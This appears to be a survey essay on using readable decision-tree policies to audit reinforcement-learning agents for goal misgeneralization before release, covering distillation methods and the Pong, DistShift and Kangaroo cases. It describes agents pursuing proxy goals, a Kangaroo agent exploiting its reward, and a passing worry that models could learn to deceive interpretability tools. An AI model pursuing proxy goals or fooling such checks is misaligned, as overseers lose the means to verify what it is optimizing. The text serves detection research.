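# Interpretable-policy audits as a pre-deployment check for goal misgeneralization

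## Goal misgeneralization and what a check before release would have to show

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation of its surroundings, such as the pixels of a game screen, picks an action, and sometimes receives a number called the reward. The surroundings change and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers so that the agent more often makes choices that brought more reward. The training distribution describes which situations the agent meets during training and how often it meets each one, but after release the agent will meet other situations.

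Designers choose the reward to represent the intended goal, which is what they want the agent to achieve. Sometimes a different goal, called a proxy goal, earns the same reward in training but requires different behavior in other situations. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a proxy goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In their definition, which is based on observable behavior, an agent scores badly in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue some other reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which excludes failures from plain inability. Neither definition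 requires the network to want anything or to contain a stored goal, so an auditor may have no written goal to find in the policy. The auditor can hope to find cues, which are features of the situation that the agent's choices depend on, and infer the goal from them.

Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with a capability failure, in which the agent becomes incompetent. Shah and colleagues show both in a single agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in a particular order, usually by following an expert bot that knew the order. Flipping the agent's view upside down caused a capability failure, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent steered around obstacles as well as ever and followed the bot from penalty to penalty, although its observations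 included the penalties. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, and also worse than one that does nothing, which usually ends up with a reward of about 0 or 1.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to distinguish goal misgeneralization from failures that are not goal-directed. They compare two probabilities for the path τ that the agent took in the new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is the path's probability averaged over agents that each pursue some goal. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability averaged over fixed rules that map observations to actions without pursuing a goal. If reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid, on paths they had generated to imitate each kind of failure. The calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a path that headed for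 the goal's old position, and 0.07 to a path that wandered until it hit a memorized route. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so it is more useful for defining goal misgeneralization than for detecting it.

Goal misgeneralization can also be confused with reward misspecification, in which the agent does exactly what the designers rewarded. Suppose they want an agent to collect a coin but reward it for every step to the right. If the agent runs straight past the coin, the error is in the reward the designers chose. Langosco and colleagues explain in a footnote that an agent with a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way but still scores highly, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

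Outside games, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from a faulty reward. OpenAI tuned InstructGPT, a language model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training contained mostly innocent questions, in which case "be informative" was a proxy goal. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, and if the raters preferred answers like this one, the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can also have both faults at once.

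### The CoinRun experiment

The founding result comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a program generates each level. The agent starts at the left end and has to dodge enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network from pixels alone for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. It had to learn to play the game because there were too many levels to rely on memorized sequences of moves, as an agent trained on only a few levels can.

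When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The reward had been correct, because the agent got its 10 points if and only if it collected the coin. But in every level the agent had seen before, getting the coin and going right required the same behaviour, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

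To see how persistent the fault was, they trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the training levels. They counted failures of skill, where the agent died or got stuck, separately from pursuit of the wrong goal, where it missed the coin but reached the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the wrong-goal runs, and more randomization reduced them further.

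An agent that isn't pursuing the coin will still sometimes run into it by chance, so they also measured how often an agent would pass through an invisible coin. Even agents that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed it somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, which suggests that the coin slightly influenced their behavior. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds and found no such effect. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They also used a slightly different fix, varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of every training level, and the resulting agents collected coins placed anywhere.

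In the original study, Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent that runs to the end of a level is heading right or heading for the wall. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent carried on through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, so the proxy goal was "move right". Their training method also trains a second part of the network, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was in view. An auditor who inspected only the critic would therefore have found a different wrong goal from the one the agent acted on.

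### Why a high training score cannot reveal the fault

If the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that pursues the end of the level collect identical rewards, so scores on those levels cannot distinguish them. Testing on held-out levels does not help either if they come from the same generator.

The score can also be uninformative when training contains a few situations that separate the goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Rewards are scaled so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the agent's reward. An agent that always pursues the proxy goal loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average shortfall is at most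 α. Real training never finds the perfect policy. If it stops somewhere within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, it may return the proxy-seeking agent. In CoinRun, if the coin were out of place in one level in a thousand and the agent missed it every time, the average score would drop from 10 to 9.99, too small a change to notice.

The theorem shows only that the wrong policy can pass. Whether training produces that policy depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn. Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues qualify the 2% figure from CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues tested nothing between 0 and 2%. In small maze games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of levels that separate the goals from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Standard training still produced the wrong goal in two of three games until the share reached about 10%, while in the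 third game 1% was enough to prevent it. No safe percentage seems to carry over from one environment to another.

A clean audit of one agent is weak evidence about another agent trained with the same recipe. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it sees. When they offered each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, most navigated competently, but many went for the line while others went for the gem. Screens make yellow from red and green light, and some agents had apparently learned to detect the line through the red channel and others through the green. Training had given them no reason to prefer either channel. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, some had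 preferences that no other agent shared.

A more encouraging finding for anyone hoping to infer a goal from a policy is that agents' preferences outside training can be mostly coherent rather than noise. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape, most of them in two stages with two different targets, and then had them choose between pairs of objects they had not met together. A model that gives each object one score per agent predicted which object the agent would pick more often in about 90% of the pairs held out from fitting. Earlier training also affected these preferences, as agents kept favouring features of the first target after training on the second, even where the second target did not share them.

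### The proposed check and the jobs it might do

If the score cannot expose a proxy goal, an auditor can try inspecting the policy itself. The proposed audit converts the agent's policy into a readable policy, meaning a small decision tree, rule list or program that a person can follow, and searches it for cues the agent should not be using. In CoinRun, a branch that depends on the coin's position would be reassuring, while a policy that never refers to the coin would be strong evidence of a proxy goal.

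In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) read an agent's decision tree in this way. The agent consistently solved a small grid game in which the target square and the lava never move. Its tree showed that it had learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava, but contained nothing about reaching the target. When they moved the target and the lava, the agent got stuck. They present this as goal misgeneralization, though by the strict definition it is closer to a capability failure. The best-known finding of this kind is a Pong player that chose its moves based on its opponent's paddle.

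Unlike ordinary testing, an audit of a readable policy doesn't require the auditor to guess the fault beforehand. Anyone who suspects that an agent is ignoring the coin can test this by moving the coin. But as Shah and colleagues stress, it is hard to anticipate every feature that stayed fixed in training and might change later, and few designers of a maze game would have listed "red channel or green channel" among those features. A readable policy might reveal an unsuspected cue, but the auditor must still recognize the cue as wrong, and the policy must be short enough to go through. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, ask that a policy be compact enough to read and simulate, since being explicit in form is not sufficient.

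Marton and colleagues trained their decision tree directly, so the policy they read was the one that chose the actions. In a release decision, the original agent is usually a neural network, and the auditor trains a readable surrogate to imitate its choices, a process called distillation. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that produces compact tree programs from trained agents within minutes. But the developer releases the network, and Marton and colleagues warn that when a distilled tree loses information, the reader can no longer be sure of interpreting the real policy.

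How much that matters depends on what the audit is for. The least demanding use is to flag suspected misgeneralization for further testing. If the surrogate relies on an odd cue, the auditor can design an environment variant, a changed version of the training environment in which two cues or goals that used to agree now disagree. The auditor then runs the original agent in the variant and judges the suspicion by how the agent behaves there. The surrogate can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because a mistaken suspicion only leads to one extra test.

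Explaining a known fault requires more, because the cue in the surrogate has to be the one that drives the original agent, and several explanations will usually fit the same failure. "Heads for the wall" and "moves right" fitted the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well until the wall became permeable. A developer who retrains against the wrong explanation may fail to fix the fault.

Certifying that an agent is sound is the hardest task, because the auditor has to be confident that no proxy goal will take over in any situation the agent is likely to meet after release, including situations that nobody has tried. Matching the agent's choices on training levels can't settle this, because different goals can lead to the same choices there, just as they can earn the same training score. If the CoinRun agent were distilled on its own training levels, a tree that heads for the coin and a tree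 that heads right would match its choices equally well. If the distillation happened to produce the first tree, a reader would pass a faulty agent because the tree imitated it perfectly on those levels. A certificate therefore needs evidence that surrogate and agent agree outside the training distribution, where such evidence is hardest to get. For more capable systems, Shah and colleagues also worry that selecting models by what interpretability tools reveal could produce a model that deceives the tools as well.

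The audit also needs a track record. Its miss rate is the share of faulty agents that it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound agents that it flags. An audit used only to flag suspect agents can tolerate a fair number of false alarms, and even misses, as long as nobody treats an unflagged agent as approved. If the audit is used to certify agents, the miss rate is almost all that matters. How reassuring a pass is also depends on how common faulty agents are, and there is little evidence on that because many of the known examples, as Shah and colleagues say of their own, come from environments that researchers built to produce the fault.

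## Extracting a readable policy from a trained agent

The auditor can distil a readable surrogate from the original agent, or the developer can train a readable policy from scratch and release it in place of the network. Distillation doesn't reduce performance, because the developer still releases the original network, but the auditor reads only an imitation of it. If the developer releases the readable policy instead, the auditor can read the policy that will be deployed, but it has to perform the task well enough to be worth releasing.

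Training a new tree also reveals little about an existing network, because the tree might learn a different goal, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents did when only the random seed changed. An auditor who receives a finished network therefore has to distil it.

### Copying recorded choices

Most readable policies in this field are decision trees. A tree is a set of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is above a certain height, and each answer leads to another test or to an action. Researchers usually give a tree's size in nodes, counting both the tests and the actions at the ends of the branches.

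The simplest way to distil a tree, called behaviour cloning, is to record the situation and the original agent's chosen action at every step, then fit the tree to the records. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why its errors compound. Suppose a run lasts T steps, and the tree picks a wrong action with probability ε in the kinds of situation that the agent meets. If each mistake had no further effect, the tree would make about Tε of them per run. But one mistake can lead to situations the recordings never covered, where the tree may keep making mistakes until the run ends. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with probability ε at each, and it can spoil up to T steps, so the total can reach T²ε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, this would raise the number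 of mistakes from one every ten runs to 100 in every run. The second figure is a worst case, but on some tasks mistakes do grow this fast.

Ross and colleagues saw the problem in two video games. In a kart race, a program trained to copy a human driver kept falling off the track however many laps they recorded, because the laps were similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well ahead of an obstacle. A program trained to copy it often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of getting away from them.

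A surrogate tree that plays badly is a problem for an auditor, even though nobody is going to release it, because the parts that deal with unfamiliar situations would be guesswork. Those are the situations where an agent pursuing a proxy goal behaves differently from one pursuing the intended goal.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first round is plain behaviour cloning. In each later round, the surrogate plays, and the auditor records what the original agent would have done in every situation the surrogate reaches. The auditor adds these records to the old ones and fits a new surrogate to the whole pool. The pool gradually fills with situations that the surrogate's own mistakes lead to, each labelled with how the original agent would respond. After a set number of rounds, the auditor keeps whichever surrogate did best in validation.

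The surrogate's total cost then exceeds the original agent's by at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the pooled situations. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the original agent takes over immediately afterwards. If the agent can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the run. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

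In the kart game, after 15 rounds of about 1,000 new records each, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off the track. It also did much better than plain copying in Super Mario Bros., although the early rounds filled the pool with near-identical records of Mario stuck in one place. Letting the expert make some of the moves in those rounds raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long.

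Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilling about 40,000 policies from trained networks. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

To use DAgger, the auditor needs a simulator in which the surrogate can act and must be able to run the original agent on any situation that comes up, so recordings alone are not enough. Because the agent is a network, it can label these situations with very little compute, whereas labels from a human driver would be expensive.

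### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that this produces much larger trees than necessary, because the tree spends nodes on choices that hardly matter. Their alternative, Q-DAgger, uses a function that many training methods produce anyway. Q(s, a) estimates the total reward still to come if the agent takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. V(s) is the same estimate for the action that the agent itself would choose. Each situation gets the weight

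w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

which is the reward that the worst available action would throw away. In Pong, the weight is close to zero while the ball is travelling towards the opponent, since there is plenty of time to correct any move. It is large just before the ball reaches the player's own paddle.

VIPER is the version of Q-DAgger for decision trees. It runs the same loop as DAgger, but before fitting each tree it draws a new sample from the pool, choosing records with probability proportional to their weight. It fits the tree with CART, a standard algorithm that works from the top down, picking at each node the test that best separates the actions. For agents that have no Q function and only give a probability for each action, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability instead, so a situation gets a high weight if the agent almost never takes one of the actions there.

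In theory, the weighting removes the factor u from DAgger's guarantee. But the proof doesn't cover trees, because it assumes a kind of smooth optimization problem and fitting a tree isn't one, so the evidence for VIPER with trees is experimental. On Pong, VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten sampled games each, copying a network that won every point, for the maximum score of 21. VIPER matched that score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459.

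These trees suited their purpose, which was to let a computer prove properties of the policy, but a person would struggle to read 769 nodes. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart required only a tree with a single test.

An example that Bastani and colleagues use to justify the weighting also shows how it could mislead an auditor. An agent walks left along a corridor to an exit just short of the end, where it collects the full reward, while the far right end offers a slightly smaller one. A policy that always goes left agrees with the agent everywhere except at the exit, but it walks past the exit and earns nothing, whereas one that always goes right earns nearly the full reward despite disagreeing with the agent almost everywhere. Q-DAgger's weighting favors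 the policy that goes right, which suits someone who wants a tree that performs well, but a reader of that tree would conclude that the agent was heading right. A tree with one test could follow the agent to the exit, so the danger is greatest when the tree is too small for the task. This matters for audits because a tree has to be small for people to read it.

The features given to an extracted tree also limit what it can reveal. In VIPER's Pong experiment, the network played from pixels, but the tree received only the ball's position and velocity and the movement of the player's own paddle. No tree built from those features could have revealed that a player was following its opponent's paddle. Auditors therefore have to include features that the agent should not use.

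### INTERPRETER as a worked procedure

INTERPRETER, the method in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, is designed to produce programs short enough to read. For Atari games, it starts from an object-centric state, which lists the objects on the screen with their current and previous coordinates. A separate tool reads this list from the game's memory.

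The first step is to mask every feature that never changes, such as the horizontal position of the paddles in Pong. In the submarine game Seaquest, this cuts the number of features from 172 to 54. The next step adds the difference between each pair of features. An ordinary test compares one feature with a fixed number, so a tree can express "the paddle is above the ball" only through a long series of tests on the two heights. When the difference is itself a feature, one test is enough. On the Atari games, no tree without differences came close to the original agent's score, even with many nodes. Masking comes first because it reduces the number of pairs, in Seaquest from 14,706 to 1,431. Without it, the fitting ran out of memory in the games with the most features.

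INTERPRETER next runs the DAgger or Q-DAgger loop for ten rounds of 10,000 steps each. After each round, CART fits a tree to the pooled records, with a limit on the number of leaves, the nodes that hold actions. A tree with K leaves has 2K − 1 nodes. INTERPRETER then takes the tree that scored best in the game, rewrites it as nested if-else statements in Python, and merges branches that lead to the same action. Extraction takes a few minutes on a laptop processor, most of it spent playing the game. One of the Pong programs has six if-statements and scores 15.5 out of 21.

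Masking features that never vary does no harm as long as all the records come from the training environment, because a tree can't use those features anyway. But a feature that stayed fixed in training may be the one that separates two goals. If the auditor adds records from an environment variant in which that feature varies, the mask has to take those records into account.

The differences also make the policy harder to read. The developers argue that people can easily understand them, which is true of the distance between a paddle and a ball. But the Seaquest program they print also subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical position, and it is hard to say what cue that could be.

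With 64 nodes, the programs matched or outscored the original agents on six of eight Atari games. The developers describe the scores on the other two as comparable, though they also report that no program of up to 64 nodes matched the agent in Tennis. In Pong, Asterix and Space Invaders, 16 nodes were enough to outscore the agent. An auditor should be wary of such a result, because a program that outscores the agent must sometimes act differently. In simulated robot tasks, programs matched the agents on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control the two-legged Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. INTERPRETER also needs a competent agent to copy, because networks that had not finished learning gave noisy records and poor trees.

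In one experiment, the original policy was a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize, which applied 27, 35 and 54 units of fertilizer at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. INTERPRETER reproduced the rule's actions perfectly with a program containing five tests. Those tests compare a nitrogen reading with the days since planting, the growth stage, the weight of the grain and the plants' biomass, but the rule, as the developers describe it, is based on the number of days since sowing. Someone reading the program to learn which cues the expert used would conclude that the expert was responding to the condition of the crop.

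### Does the weighting help?

The INTERPRETER experiments also cast doubt on Bastani and colleagues' main claim. On Atari Pong, programs from DAgger and Q-DAgger scored about the same at any given size. The set-up differed from theirs in several ways that could explain this. The original agents were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that produces action probabilities but no Q function, so the weights had to be calculated from the logarithms of those probabilities. The trees could also test differences between features, and the experimenters limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues had limited the depth.

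Kohler and colleagues' larger comparison was more favourable to Q-DAgger, which gave the best surrogates on object-centric Atari games, although plain DAgger did best on the simulated robots. They considered PPO agents unsuitable for Q-DAgger because they lack a Q function. A genuine Q function may therefore be what makes the weighting worthwhile, but neither study isolates that factor. An auditor who has a Q function can run both versions, since each takes minutes.

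The same comparison is a reason for caution about the six-out-of-eight result. The surrogates almost always matched the original agents on simple control tasks, but on average they fell well short on the robots and the Atari games. That average includes linear formulas and trees of many sizes, so it is a poor estimate of how well the best program an auditor could obtain would match the agent. Still, it suggests that auditors need to check the match each time on complex tasks.

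### SCoBots

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, which fall between distillation and direct training. Every stage between the screen and the agent's action uses quantities a person can understand.

An object extractor first turns the screen into a list of objects with their type, position, size, colour and orientation. A fixed set of functions then computes relations, such as the distance between two objects along one axis or the speed of an object. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these quantities, using PPO for 20 million frames. VIPER then distils the network into a decision tree, which plays the game. In a skiing game, one branch steers right when the skier and the left-hand flag are more than 15 pixels apart horizontally.

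Computing the relations in advance helps for the same reason that differences help INTERPRETER. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games. The small networks did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can compute distances itself.

On all nine games, the guided trees scored about as well as networks trained on pixels, or better. To guide them, the researchers had removed features they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards of their own. In the skiing game, the unguided version did worse than random play. Guidance is useful for repairing an agent, but it interferes with an audit because it may remove the cue that the agent would otherwise have misused. An auditor who wants to know what ordinary training produces should read the unguided version.

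Even then, the tree comes from a new agent that learned from object lists. The tree can suggest faults to look for in an existing network that plays from pixels, as it did in Pong, but it does not describe that network.

### Training the tree directly with SYMPOL

Marton and colleagues avoid distillation with a method called SYMPOL. They had to overcome a mismatch between decision trees and the usual training algorithms, which improve a policy through many small adjustments to its parameters, each of which should change the behaviour slightly. In a tree, moving the threshold of a test a little usually changes nothing, and switching the test to another feature can change the behaviour completely.

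Earlier researchers avoided this problem by using soft trees, in which each test sends a situation partly down both branches. Soft trees are easy to train but hard to read, so the researchers converted them into ordinary trees afterwards, often with a large drop in performance. In Marton and colleagues' experiments on balancing a pole on a cart, soft trees scored the maximum of 500 before conversion and 128 after.

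SYMPOL starts with a full decision tree seven tests deep. For each test, it stores a score and a threshold for every feature. When the tree chooses an action, each test uses only the feature with the highest score and rounds the result to yes or no, so the tree behaves like an ordinary hard decision tree. When the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the tree's parameters, it ignores the rounding and treats each test as if it were smooth, a technique called a straight-through operator. The tree stays in its final, readable form throughout training, so no information is lost by converting it afterward.

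A change near the top of the tree can send almost every situation down a different branch, which makes training unstable. Marton and colleagues compensate by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on. They also keep a neural network as the critic, which estimates future reward, because it isn't used after training and so doesn't need to be readable. A million steps of training took less than 30 seconds on average.

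The full tree has 255 nodes, but many branches are redundant, and the pruned trees averaged 50.5 nodes. Trees that Marton and colleagues distilled from networks averaged 60.3 nodes with a depth limit of five and 291.6 with a limit of eight. The table gives average rewards over 25 test episodes on five control tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled tree (depth 8) | Neural network |
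|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| MountainCar | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

On three of the tasks, a developer would lose almost no performance by releasing the tree. On LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, few developers would accept a score of −57 when they could have 241. Distillation scored even lower there, but a distilled tree doesn't have to control the spacecraft. The comparison may also be unfair to distillation, because the distilled trees had no access to differences between features.

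Trees did better in small grid games, where the agent has to notice whether a wall or a square of lava is next to it. SYMPOL roughly equalled the neural network in most of these games and beat it in one lava game, scoring 0.953 to the network's 0.760. Readable policies seem to sacrifice the least performance where the world consists of distinct objects, and the most where the agent has to control smooth physical motion.

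Other methods produce a tree without distillation, but they are harder to scale. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) reformulates the task so that ordinary neural-network training yields a tree. It was a response to the poor performance of distilled trees when no tree approximates the original agent well. Marton and colleagues object that the reformulated task is harder to learn, which limits the method to very simple problems. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) instead optimizes the tree itself, and reports that VIPER's trees do not offer the best available trade-off between size and performance. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) extends the training method behind SYMPOL to ensembles of trees. These can perform better than a single tree, but a policy made of hundreds of trees would be of little use to a reader.

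The next table compares what an auditor needs for each route with what the route yields.

| Route | Simulator access | Features for the tree | Train a new agent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Not needed if recordings exist | Any readable list | No | A surrogate that is unreliable away from the agent's usual path |
| DAgger | Yes, with the original agent available to label situations | Any readable list | No | A surrogate that can recover from its own mistakes; 7,967 nodes for a perfect Pong score |
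| VIPER | As for DAgger, plus Q values or action probabilities | Any readable list | No | A smaller surrogate; 769 nodes for a perfect Pong score |
| INTERPRETER | As for DAgger; Q values optional | Object list for Atari; differences added automatically | No | A Python program of up to 64 nodes, which failed on Walker2d and Hopper |
| SCoBots | Yes | Object list and a chosen set of relations | Yes | A tree distilled from the new agent |
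| SYMPOL | Yes | Any readable list | Yes | A tree that is itself the policy for release; 50.5 nodes on average |

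## Reading the policy for a wrong goal: the cases found so far

Once the policy is in readable form, the auditor compares the cues the policy tests with the cues the intended goal requires. The researchers who found the cases below took much the same steps, though they did not follow a written protocol.

The auditor starts by writing down the intended goal and what an agent would have to notice to achieve it. In Pong, the agent slides a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent's paddle. To do this, the agent needs to know the ball's position and direction, and the position of its own paddle. The opponent's position might help the agent aim, but it can reach the ball without knowing that. The auditor should write this list before reading the policy, because people can usually think of a good reason for a cue once they have seen the policy use it.

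The auditor then lists the cues the policy tests and the action that follows each one. A missing required cue is a warning, and so is a cue the goal doesn't need. Neither proves a fault, because another feature may carry the same information as the missing cue, and the unneeded cue may be in a branch that rarely matters.

To test this suspicion, the auditor builds a variant of the environment in which the opponent stops tracking the ball, and runs the agent there. If the agent positions its paddle by looking at the opponent's, it should start missing the ball. An agent with the right goal must still be able to succeed in the variant, because otherwise a failure wouldn't be evidence that the agent relies on the opponent's paddle.

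### Pong

Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong fault in one of their SCoBots trees. They had trained the agent without guidance, so the tree could use every object on the screen. In the game state they examined, the agent chose its move based on the vertical distance between the two paddles. They concluded that it was largely ignoring the ball.

This did not show in the score. The agent won by an average of 17.2 points out of a possible 21, compared with 14.6 for a human reference player.

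The explanation is that the game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the height of the ball with a small delay, which Delfosse and colleagues describe as previously unknown. To measure how closely it follows, they had a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between the heights was 99.6%, where 100% means an exact straight-line relationship. An agent that matched the opponent's height would therefore nearly always be level with the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent may even have been a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

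They tested the suspicion with two variants. In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but goes on playing. In LazyEnemy, it stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball, so its height no longer matches the ball's when the agent has to get into position. In NoEnemy, the readable agent dropped to the level of random play, as did neural networks that had learned from pixels, including some trained with a different algorithm, deep Q-learning. Several kinds of agent therefore shared the weakness suspected from reading the tree.

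Delfosse and colleagues then deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. The new agent played both ordinary Pong and NoEnemy. Retraining repaired the fault and also served as a control, because it showed that an agent can win NoEnemy without seeing the opponent. The new agent scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, so the score there barely distinguishes it from the faulty one.

They also tried leaving the opponent in view and adding a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height, and they report that these agents did not rely on the opponent either. This second repair requires the designer to know which cue is right, whereas the first requires knowing which is wrong.

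The reading was fairly weak evidence because it followed one path through the tree at one moment of play. The case rests mainly on the NoEnemy result.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* prints a whole Pong program, which allows a more thorough reading. Five of the program's six tests use the ball's position, usually compared with that of the agent's own paddle. The other test uses the height of the opponent's paddle. When the ball is towards the opponent's side of the screen, this test alone decides which way the agent's paddle moves.

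An auditor could predict from this that the program would do worse in LazyEnemy. The opponent there stops as soon as it has hit the ball, while the ball is still on that side, so the program would be steering by a height that no longer tracks the ball's. The developers replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in that one test, without retraining. The edited program did as well as before on ordinary Pong and avoided the drop in LazyEnemy.

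The developers also ranked the features in their small programs by importance, and for Pong the distance between the agent's paddle and the ball came first. An auditor who looked only at this ranking would probably have missed the problem and passed the program. The edit changes only the program, so a developer who planned to release the original network would still have to retrain it.

*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares two authors with the SCoBots work, points out that giving an agent a list of objects does not break the correlation between them. An agent that receives the two heights as separate numbers can still use the wrong one. Dillies and colleagues built COMET to identify which quantities in a game drive which others. The tool searches for short formulas that predict how the values in the game's memory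 change from step to step.

The researchers gave COMET one game of Pong played by a person, about 8,000 steps long. COMET correctly identified the memory values that hold the ball's speed, but it also produced a wrong rule, that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed. The paddle actually moves down when the ball is below it. The search selected the wrong rule because it was simpler and fitted the vast majority of the steps. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, COMET's formula for the cars included a memory value that stays at −1 until the game is over. When the researchers altered that value, the cars' speed did not change.

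The same mistake is possible with a distilled tree, so a test on the opponent's height may reflect the network's behavior or an accident of fitting. Dillies and colleagues propose adding interventions to COMET, such as changing the ball's speed and checking whether the opponent's movement changes with it. Running the original agent in LazyEnemy is the same kind of intervention.

### DistShift

Marton and colleagues found an agent that followed the wall in the grid game DistShift. The warning there was a missing cue, rather than an extra one as in Pong. The goal square is always in the top right corner during training, and the agent sees only a patch three squares wide and three deep. The researchers chose this limit to make the tree easy to draw.

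The SYMPOL tree avoids lava and keeps an empty square on the agent's left. This takes the agent along the wall, and in the training room this route happens to end at the goal. The tree does not respond to the goal square when it comes into view, as an agent trying to reach the goal would have to.

Marton and colleagues then placed the goal and the lava at random. In one run, the agent followed the wall until it reached the lava and got stuck. In another, it passed right next to the goal and got stuck at the lava further on. They say that uninterpretable policies behave the same way.

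They fixed the fault by retraining on random layouts, a technique called domain randomization. The new tree has seven tests, and four of them check for the goal. For instance, if the goal is on the left, the agent turns left. With this tree, the agent reached the goal in the random layouts they show. It had the same small view as the first agent, so the view did not cause the first agent's failure. However, they show only example runs and give no success rate over a large number of layouts.

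Reading the policy also revealed less here than it did in Pong. DistShift was built to test for misgeneralization, and anyone told that the goal never moves in training could guess that the agent might not be looking for it. Marton and colleagues confirmed their reading with a simple test, moving the goal, although they argue that without a readable policy an auditor would need external tools or complex test cases to detect the fault. Marton's 2026 thesis presents the case again without further tests.

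### Kangaroo and Seaquest

In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor, where monkeys hold her joey captive. Delfosse and colleagues found that their unguided agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. They attributed this to the game's reward, which is higher for punching monkeys than for climbing to the joey. They added a reward for moving in the right direction along each floor and for going upwards, and the agents trained with it completed the level every time.

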